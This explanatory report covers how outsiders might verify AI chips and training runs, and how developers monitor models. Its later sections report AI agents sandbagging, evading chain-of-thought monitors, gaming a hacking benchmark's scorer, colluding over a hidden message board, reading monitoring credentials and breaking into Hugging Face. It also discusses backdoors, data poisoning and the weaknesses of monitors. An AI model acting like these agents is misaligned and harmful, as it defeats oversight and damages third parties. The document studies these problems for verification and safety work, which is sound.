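The more serious weakness is that someone could extract the key from a chip and have another machine answer in the chip's place, so that the timing would describe the wrong machine. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying chips by small physical differences between them rather than by a key. The method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. The owner can also unplug the chip. A regulator would notice that it had stopped answering, but would need an inspection to learn whether it was broken,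 in storage or in use offline.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports an estimate that several dozen landmarks would be needed, while AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research that achieved good accuracy worldwide with fewer than 500. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports a successful, though rudimentary, prototype on Nvidia's H100.

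### What Nvidia and Congress have done

In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own opt-in monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, which customers install themselves. It runs on the computer that hosts the chips and sends data about their condition to Nvidia. It also supports attestation, in which a chip signs measurements of its configuration and Nvidia's servers compare them with the expected values. These checks establish that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. Nvidia says they run daily or on demand. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia separately developed a way to estimate a chip's location from chip data and network delays.

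On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has given no start date or list of covered chips, and that no outside party has checked the 100,000 figure. Even if correct, that figure is smaller than the 161,000 chips in the example's larger run.

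The software may also miss many chips that smugglers have already moved. Nvidia supports attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, and the processors that C4ADS traced were all older (A100s, H100s and a type based on the AD102 design).

The US Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests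 for comment. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's later decision make Foster's account easier to believe, at least for tracking at the level of countries.

The Act is close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed in early December 2026 to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

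Passing the Chip Security Act would not guarantee that chips' locations are checked by signal delay. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and counts periodic on-site audits or inventories as one. Rehman claims no legal expertise but sensibly objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips before they arrive. Unannounced visits would provide better evidence, and would also work for older chips that cannot run the new software.

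### Images, power and permits

Satellite images can help find chips that no registry lists. Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity from its cooling fans, which works because almost all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. Thermal images may also indicate whether the site is running. Neither kind of image would show whether the site is being used to train an AI model or to run a video service.

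Finding an unknown site is much harder than measuring a known one. Suppose a country has 5,000 industrial buildings large enough to hold the 9-megawatt run, and one of them does. Suppose also that analysts have a method that flags a hidden AI site 90 percent of the time and an ordinary building 2 percent of the time. The method would flag about 100 ordinary buildings and probably the AI site, so each flagged building would have only about a 1 percent chance of being the right one. Inspectors might manage 100 visits in a friendly country, but in an unfriendly one they would need some other reason to pick a building, such as a shipment of chips that disappeared nearby. This also supports Scher and Thiergart's order of priorities. For a run that needs only 0.3 megawatts, images would add very little.

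Construction permits, grid connections and electricity contracts give similar information, often before the building opens. They record planned or maximum capacity, which may be well above what the operator uses. A government running a secret project could also keep these records out of public view or generate power on site.

Power records are more useful alongside a count of chips. If an operator declares 5,000 chips of the kind in the example, its site should draw about 7 megawatts. If the site draws 14 megawatts, the excess may come from undeclared chips, but it may also come from ordinary servers or inefficient cooling. Malaysia may soon have the records for such comparisons. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose both their AI chip imports and their power use.

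Private contracts can also show how much power capacity a company has leased. Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended its contract in April and reallocated 68.4 megawatts of capacity. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that would supply about 49,000 chips. An investigator could compare this figure with the number of chips Megaspeed bought, but would still have to find out how many it had installed.

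### Who is renting the chips?

A company can rent chips over the internet instead of importing them. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country.

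The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' peak speed, or about 750 H100s. That is low by the standards of frontier training. At the speeds in the example, 750 chips would take more than two years to complete the 2 × 10²⁵ run. But if efficiency improved threefold a year, after three years a project could match that run's capability in 90 days with 240 chips, well under the threshold.

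The rule relies on cloud providers knowing their customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of a data centre's customer checks, including whether owners from restricted countries control its customers directly or indirectly. BIS also adds together the capacity of linked data centres that share work. A data centre that later starts serving a restricted customer may need authorisation for chips it already has. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if a data centre refuses to provide the information, BIS will presume the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

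BIS also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for recipients with US headquarters, subject to reporting. Katten describes the reporting as monthly. These reports could regularly show the US government where some of the largest buyers are installing chips.

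Customer checks are an organisational method and depend on honest declarations. A customer can lie about its owners or rent through an intermediary, and the rule covers intermediaries only if someone discovers them. Location software cannot detect either evasion, because a chip in Malaysia responds to a landmark server just as quickly whoever is renting it.

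## Can an outsider check what a training run did?

A government can know how many chips a data centre has and who rents them without knowing what the chips are computing. As Shavit points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), training a model to benefit society takes the same hardware as training one for criminals, and the two differ at most in their code and data. The developer could show what it trained by handing over its code, data and weights, but these are its main trade secrets, and anyone who obtained the weights could run the model. The outsider therefore needs evidence that is hard to fake and reveals very little else.

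Papers on this problem call the outsider the verifier. Shavit assumes that the developer would like to break a rule but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. Such a developer can't refuse inspection, because refusal would look like guilt, as it does in a financial audit. This makes the verifier's job easier, since it only has to make getting caught likely enough to deter the developer.

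With a true record of the run, the verifier could check compliance with many kinds of rules. The record would show how much compute the developer used, whether the training text included code for breaking into computers, and how much of the training was reinforcement learning. Rules could also combine conditions. For example, a treaty might allow large amounts of reinforcement learning on coding only if the resulting model scores below a set level on a hacking test.

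### Shavit's scheme

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so during training each chip holds a piece of the weights, which changes after every step. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, should pause the work at random moments and copy that piece to the developer's own storage. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy, a short string that would be completely different if a single bit of the copy changed, and stores the hash where only the firmware can write. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but it stops the developer from later passing off other weights as the ones on the chip. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in innocuous weights just beforehand.

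The developer keeps a "training transcript" containing the data in the order the model saw it, the settings of the run and a series of checkpoints. When the verifier finds a hash of model weights on a chip, the developer has to produce the transcript of a run that had exactly those weights at some point. Each piece of the weights consists of millions or billions of numbers, so a different run would almost certainly never produce the same piece.

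To protect its secrets, the developer at first hands over only hashes of the transcript. Later it loads the real files onto a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The cluster checks that the files match the hashes, tests whether the transcript is genuine, and runs programs that look for broken rules. The verifier sees only the results of these checks.

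The last part of the scheme is a chip registry, from which inspectors choose chips at random. They check serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for tampering. Shavit accepts that a developer with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's own security, but expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector would notice.

Inspectors could catch a large run by checking a small share of a company's chips. In one of Shavit's examples, a company owns 100,000 H100s and spreads a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ FLOP over a year, which takes 314 of them at full speed. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so after 30 days about 95 percent of the 314 hold at least one. A chip chosen at random then has about a 0.3 percent chance of holding evidence, and 771 inspections a year give a 90 percent chance of finding some. For a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 60 inspections would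 be enough, but a run the size of GPT-3's (3 × 10²³) would take about 24,300. These figures are for runs that reach twice the legal limit, because a snapshot saved before a run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation.

Shavit also estimates what it would take to monitor 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

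Shavit presents this as a design with unsolved problems. The firmware can't easily tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer let the verifier monitor. Many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. The hardest problem was that nobody had a reliable way to tell a genuine transcript from a fake one.

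### Re-running parts of the record

The best-known approach is to repeat some of the training and check whether the result matches. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Proof-of-Learning* for a different purpose, to let a company prove that it had trained a model someone else had stolen. The company saves checkpoints at intervals and records which data it used between them. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

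Repeating a training run will not produce exactly the same model, because chips and low-level software introduce tiny random differences. Jia and colleagues measured this error in small image classifiers trained on 50,000 pictures, expressing it as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating a whole run with the same starting weights and data order gave an error of 0.955 for the smaller classifier, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Software settings that suppress randomness reduced this to 0.569, but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. A verifier therefore has to check short segments, even with enough computing power to repeat the whole run.

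To save effort, Jia and colleagues re-ran only the segments with the largest changes in the weights, because they expected forgeries to contain big jumps. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed that a forger can exploit this rule to control which segments the verifier checks. Their forgeries took a fraction of the resources that earlier attacks did. They also concluded that a provably secure version requires a better understanding of how deep networks learn. Choosing segments at random stops the forger from controlling which ones are checked, but the forger can still hide small deviations within the tolerance for noise.

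*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adapted the method to Shavit's problem, where the forger is more dangerous. A thief gains little from a forged record that costs more than training a model honestly, but a state hiding a forbidden run might be willing to pay twice as much. The state also has the true record to work from.

One of Choi and colleagues' new tests relies on memorisation. A language model predicts a piece of text slightly better just after training on it. To measure this effect, they take the model's average prediction error on text that was kept out of training and subtract its error on that piece. If the training record is genuine, the difference should jump at the checkpoint right after the model trained on the piece and then gradually fade. The verifier only has to run the model on a sample of the text, which takes much less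 computation than training the model.

A verification protocol can also require the developer to derive the starting weights and data order from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing even one item later would produce a completely different order, which would not match the checkpoints. This makes it very hard to finish a run and then invent a harmless dataset to explain it.

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments). They also used published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, with up to a billion parameters. When sampling 1 percent of the data, the new tests used 1.3 percent as much compute as the training itself. The researchers then tried to cheat the tests by joining two separate runs, but the weights jumped at the join, and the later model showed no sign of having memorised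 the earlier data. When they invented checkpoints to smooth over the jump, the errors looked normal, but those checkpoints had not memorised the data they had supposedly just been trained on. The tests also detected when the model had skipped as little as 5 percent of the declared data in a segment.

Secretly added data is harder to find, because the verifier can't test for text it doesn't have. When Choi and colleagues added 5 percent computer code to one segment's data, the memorisation test didn't detect it. But the weights moved unusually far during that segment, and re-running it confirmed the deception. They acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. Someone might also escape detection by slightly changing the weights to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

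The protocol also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts at a task become its training data, so nobody can specify the data in advance. This gap matters more now than in 2023 because developers get more of their improvements from post-training. A verifier could still re-run some logged updates, but a determined developer would have more freedom to construct a false record.

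### How many segments are enough?

If the developer misreports a share *f* of the segments and the verifier re-runs *k* segments at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With *f* = 1 percent and *k* = 300, that chance is about 95 percent. If *f* is 0.1 percent, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. In general, a 95 percent chance takes about 3/*f* checks.

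A longer run needs hardly any more checks, so the checks repeat a smaller share of the training. The table is for a run of 100,000 segments in which the verifier never picks the same segment twice, a condition that matters only in the bottom two rows.

| False segments | Share of the run | Checks for a 95% chance | Training repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 300 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 3% |
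| 10 | 0.01% | 26,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.001% | 95,000 | 95% |

Repeating 3 percent of a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, would take 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, that would occupy about 4,800 chips for 90 days, and both sides would have to trust all of them. A less sensitive check is risky, though, because misreporting 0.1 percent of such a run would hide 5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than it took to train GPT-3.

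Dividing the run into more segments reduces the computation each check needs. With only 1,000 segments, 300 checks would repeat 30 percent of the training. But each segment needs a checkpoint, and Shavit notes that one checkpoint may take up terabytes. At 2 terabytes each, 100,000 checkpoints would fill 200 petabytes. To reduce storage, Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier pick a long segment and the developer repeat it on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often. The verifier then applies the same tests to the shorter pieces, and the process repeats until the pieces are short enough for the verifier to re-run. The memorisation tests also help, because the verifier can apply them to every segment and re-run the suspicious ones.

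The formula assumes that re-running a segment always detects a false one and never flags a true one. If it detects a false segment only half the time, the verifier needs twice as many checks. False alarms are a bigger worry. If one honest segment in 1,000 fails because of hardware noise, 3,000 checks will produce about three false alarms, and an honest developer has only a 5 percent chance of avoiding any. A looser tolerance would reduce false alarms but make forgery easier, and Fang and colleagues argue that nobody understands the noise well enough to set the best level. A sensible verifier would repeat a failed check several times before accusing anyone, since a false record should keep failing while the effects of random noise should vary between runs.

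### Cheaper and more private checks

More recent work tries to reduce the computation that checks require or the information they reveal. *PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking each training step as it happens. The auditor starts from the same weights as the trainer, repeats the update for only the last one or more layers of the network, and compares the result with what the trainer reported. This is about three times faster than a full training step, so checking every step would take about a third as long as the training. That is far more than random sampling requires, but it could catch an attack at the step where it begins.

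Seddik and colleagues tested their check against backdoors, one of the gaps that Choi and colleagues had left open. Poisoning 10 percent of the examples in a batch raised one Llama model's success rate on a hidden refusal trigger from 0.2 to 56.4 percent, though results varied widely between trials. They report that the check detects poisoning at this level. But their models had only 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and an attacker might spread fewer poisoned examples over many steps. The check also can't help if the trainer declares the poisoned data openly, because the auditor's update will then match the trainer's, so someone would have to find the problem in the data itself.

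A zero-knowledge proof would let an outsider check a training run without repeating any of it. This cryptographic method proves that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes early practical proofs of training as largely limited to demonstration models, such as logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Its own protocol is for large language models, and verification time does not increase with the length of the training run.

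Under the protocol, the developer commits to a checkpoint and proves how well it scores on an objective similar to the one used in training, which is more practical than proving every training step. This could show that a model has the properties its developer claims without revealing the weights. It is weaker evidence about the model's history, because a checkpoint that scores well on the declared data may also have learned from other data.

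### Evidence from the hardware

All these checks depend on knowing which runs need a record. If a developer can use chips undetected, it can submit a perfect transcript of one run and hide another. Engineers have proposed several ways to close this gap, which are at very different stages of development.

With **attestation**, a chip can already prove its configuration, and could also sign a statement of what it ran. This needs features including secure boot, which lets only approved firmware start, and Confidential Computing, which protects code and data while the chip is using them. Some versions of these features are already common because they improve cybersecurity. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. They also list unsolved problems, including how to verify what code does when its author has deliberately obscured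 it.

The chip's maker may be untrustworthy too. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which Ilhan and colleagues found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Some attacks alter the silicon itself, which a software update cannot repair. Attestation is therefore usable now between a cloud company and its customers, but not between rival states.

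**Recording network traffic** does not rely on the AI chips. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every data link between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all traffic in both directions and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer keeps the original traffic. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and the developer must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which replays the computation to check whether the declared work produced that traffic. The sampling formula also applies here, and Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of catching a developer who misreports 0.1 percent of the records.

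Much of the design guards against cheating by either the developer or the verifier. Optical splitters let the developer see everything that goes to the verifier, so the device can't secretly leak trade secrets. The device also rewrites parts of the packet headers and evens out the timing, because a developer could use either to send out hidden messages. The design doesn't need any processor that both sides trust. It aims to stop the results of secret training from leaving over the network, but it doesn't directly prevent the training itself. It relies on physical monitoring to detect any other way of getting data in or out.

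Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification for the device but have not built it. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Baker and colleagues also discuss devices that record the traffic between chips, which would come closer to observing the training itself. Researchers still have to work out how to use that traffic to prove that a cluster did only the work its owner declared.

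**Limiting the links between chips** is a simpler approach that aims to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow links can carry the text that a model sends to its users, but not the much larger updates that the groups would have to exchange to train a model together.

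Suppose a group sends out 100,000 tokens per second, at 200 bytes each including packaging, and so needs 20 megabytes per second. An update for a model with a trillion weights, at 2 bytes per weight, is 2 terabytes and would take about 28 hours to send at that rate. A run with 100,000 such exchanges would take more than 300 years. But if the developer compressed the updates tenfold and exchanged them only once every 100 steps, the same run would take about four months. Researchers in distributed training would need to test whether a model still learns well under those conditions, and progress there would weaken the limit.

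Reinforcement learning may also be easier to fit within these limits. Much of it consists of generating attempts at a task, which the slow links allow, although the groups would still need updated weights from time to time. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could impose such limits with minor changes to existing technology and physical access to the site, without seeing any code. This option is therefore one of the closest to being usable, but only for enforcing rules against large training runs. It can't show which data the developer used in a permitted run.

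**Classifying workloads** means inferring what the chips are doing from outside measurements, such as power use or traffic. Training makes thousands of chips exchange updates in step, while chips that answer users' questions can work more independently, so the two may leave different patterns. An operator who knows what the verifier is looking for can add pointless calculations to change the pattern. Scher and Thiergart expect classification from power use and similar measurements to be difficult when the operator is a well-resourced state. They think it would work better if the verifier had temporary access to the code, because the verifier could then learn what each known workload looks like on those particular machines. For now, classification is better suited to deciding where to inspect than to proving a violation.

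They are more hopeful about a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could check the chip's memory against the declared workload. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Power meters can also help check a site's total computation. In "compute accounting", the operator declares every job, and the verifier re-runs a sample and checks that the declared jobs add up to roughly the amount of work implied by the power readings. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the estimate is accurate to within 3 percent. Over 90 days, the operator could hide 9 × 10²³ FLOP within that margin, about three times what it took to train GPT-3. At a site 16 times larger, the operator could hide 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, not far below the total for GPT-4. The operator could also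 claim that an honest job took longer than it did and use the spare time for something else. Baker and colleagues therefore list estimating how efficiently a job should run as an open research problem.

They thought in 2025 that determined violators could probably get round both on-chip and external devices until this research made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart similarly expected most of the methods they examined to need years of work, but thought physical access to data centres could often make up for missing technology.

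### What a true record leaves out

A verifier can check only the chips it knows about. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave hidden computers out of their design, and Shavit's scheme can't reliably detect runs small enough to fit on older, unmonitored chips or consumer hardware. A developer might also do the forbidden training at a secret site, then move the weights to a monitored data centre and continue training there. Shavit would require every recorded run to start from random weights that a short seed can reproduce. Jia and colleagues would let a run start from an existing model if that model has a verified record of its own. Either rule would expose imported weights, but the second would exclude many openly published models unless their developers supplied records. Neither rule would stop someone from copying a forbidden model and using it elsewhere.

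A true record also can't establish that a model is safe. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer may follow every technical rule without the rules achieving their purpose. A transcript might prove that a model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP and on no hacking code, but the model might still be able to find security flaws through general programming ability. Shavit notes that researchers can't reliably predict such abilities from the size of a run. Someone has to test the finished model. Auditors can use the record to make those tests more useful, by identifying the right checkpoint and, as Choi and colleagues suggest, by seeing which abilities the training data might have produced.

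## What does watching the model itself reveal?

To learn what a training record leaves out, developers test what successive checkpoints can do, read the model's chain of thought, measure activity inside the network, and search the logs of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps.

### Testing what a model can do

Evaluators test a checkpoint by giving it a fixed set of tasks, and a program usually scores the answers. Repeating the test on later checkpoints shows roughly when an ability appeared. One such test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. In each task, an agent must use a specified security flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test with its usual cybersecurity filters off and let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow.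 Over many attempts, its models solved 700 of the 898 tasks at least once.

Failing a capability test proves less than passing one. A model that solves a task 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and 92 percent in 50. An evaluator who stops after 10 attempts will often miss an ability that a persistent attacker would find.

A pass can also mislead. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cites an estimate from ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to solve using the specified flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, but OpenAI's models left only 198 unsolved. Unless the estimate is too high, the models solved about 70 or more tasks without using the specified flaw. METR's understanding is that OpenAI's version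 of the test did not check how an agent obtained the flag, so a high score could partly reflect skill at cheating.

A model may also deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as its most capable broadly deployed model. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could sandbag without being caught when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors.

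### Does the model know it is being tested?

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, even without instructions to cheat. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, reported in September 2025 that awareness of being tested rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent over an experimental reinforcement learning run.

The effect on test results depends on how much the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5 percent of the tests it does not recognise and in none of those it does. If it recognised 2 percent of tests, evaluators would measure a violation rate of 4.9 percent. The measured rate would fall to about 4 percent if it recognised 20.6 percent of tests, and to 0.5 percent if it recognised 90 percent. The model would still be just as likely to break the rule when it thought nobody was testing it. An increase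 in recognition like the one in the experiment would distort the results only modestly, but a continued rise could make a dangerous model look safe.

Researchers mostly detect this awareness by reading what the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning in the chain of thought about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. If the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test, OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming". OpenAI revised the card six days after publication to stress that it measures only metagaming that models put into words. A low count could mean that a model rarely thinks about being tested, or that it rarely writes those thoughts down.

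### Reading the chain of thought

Developers can store a model's chain of thought and have a second model screen it, as OpenAI does with its internal coding agents. This works only if the chain of thought contains the reasoning that led to the model's actions. OpenAI calls this property monitorability and measures it by how much incriminating information the chain of thought contains when a model misbehaves.

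By this measure, Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the system card, which describes non-adversarial tests, where researchers did not try to influence the model's signals to the monitor, and adversarial tests, where they gave the model an incentive to evade it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that monitorability was "significantly lower" at most output lengths, even when the monitor could see the full context. Forkast reports that a measure of the model's ability to control its chain of thought rose from 16.1 percent for Sol to 60.9 percent for Astra. In some sabotage tasks, Astra evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers asked it to.

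OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also found no sign of steganography, in which a model hides its reasoning in text that seems to be about something else. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, because on harder tasks a model that cannot hide its reasoning would have to write it out. A commentary on the system card, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the claim about steganography unjustified. This objection seems reasonable, because failing to find hidden messages is weak evidence that there are none when nobody knows how the model would hide them.

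Changes in how developers build models could make the models' reasoning even harder to monitor. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's reported use of "looped Transformers". A looped network passes its intermediate results through the same layers several times before it produces the next piece of text, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could not follow their models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

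According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", meaning that it might not last. An agreement that relied on this method might have to restrict how developers design their models, and inspectors could not enforce such a restriction by counting chips.

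### Measuring activity inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal computations. Their simplest monitoring tool is a linear probe. As the model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, **h**. Researchers collect these lists from examples labelled honest or deceptive, then fit weights **w** and a constant *b* so that the score **w**·**h** + *b* is high for deceptive examples and low for honest ones. A score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm, much like the tripwires Bostrom imagined inside an AI.

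In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes could detect deception in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They trained the probes on simple examples and tried them on more realistic ones, including a scenario in which the model concealed insider trading. With a threshold that flagged 1 percent of ordinary conversations, their probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses. They still considered this performance too weak for a robust defence.

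False alarms are one reason. If a company's models gave a million responses a day and 100 were deceptive, this probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so roughly one alarm in 100 would be real. The company could still use the probe to select responses for a slower, more careful monitor to examine.

To monitor a training run, a developer could apply probes to the same test prompts at every checkpoint and investigate if the scores started to rise. But training also changes how the network represents things, so a probe fitted to an early checkpoint may stop working later, and a falling score might mean only that the probe is out of date. Researchers would have to refit it with new examples of deception, which are hard to label in a model that deceives well. Using the probe's score as a training reward could also teach the model to evade the probe rather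 than to be honest. Probes can therefore add to evidence from behaviour but cannot yet replace it.

### Searching the logs

An agent's log, or transcript, contains the commands it ran, the results, and often its chain of thought. Developers can search old logs for behaviour that nobody thought to look for at the time. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reviewed millions of logged attempts at tasks from past training and test runs. In one training run, agents had increasingly probed off-limits parts of the computer system. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed fairly flat, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data without permission, rose sharply. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing off-limits systems. A test of the finished model might have revealed the probing but not its cause.

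OpenAI also compared Astra and Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI concludes that Astra behaves better, which may be right, but Astra is also less monitorable, so more of its misbehaviour may have gone unflagged. If a monitor detected 80 percent of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40 percent of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if the two models misbehaved equally often. This problem would affect flags based on recorded actions less than flags based on the chain of thought.

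### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board where agents left each other notes. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert that staff traced to an ExploitGym run and the message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. After another alert on 5 July, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of a shared server. They took the server offline, added restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

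Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It credited the detection to a system that looks for unusual behaviour in its infrastructure, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of 17,613 actions. The first action was on 9 July, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July.

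OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion, and concerned unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. Staff connected the two events the next day, after finding Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and contacting the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Both companies had technical records of what happened, but their staff had to talk to each other to learn that they were investigating the same attack.

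OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often stated in their reasoning what they were doing. But OpenAI is making the claim in hindsight, and in June its staff received an alert and let the test continue. Agents can also target the monitor itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Developers therefore need to keep monitoring records where the monitored agents cannot reach them.

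### What METR could establish afterwards

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection might have made the agents look more single-minded than they were. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts in total, excluding overlaps, and a copy of the board.

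The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR concluded from the chains of thought that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders, and estimated that the available transcripts covered slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

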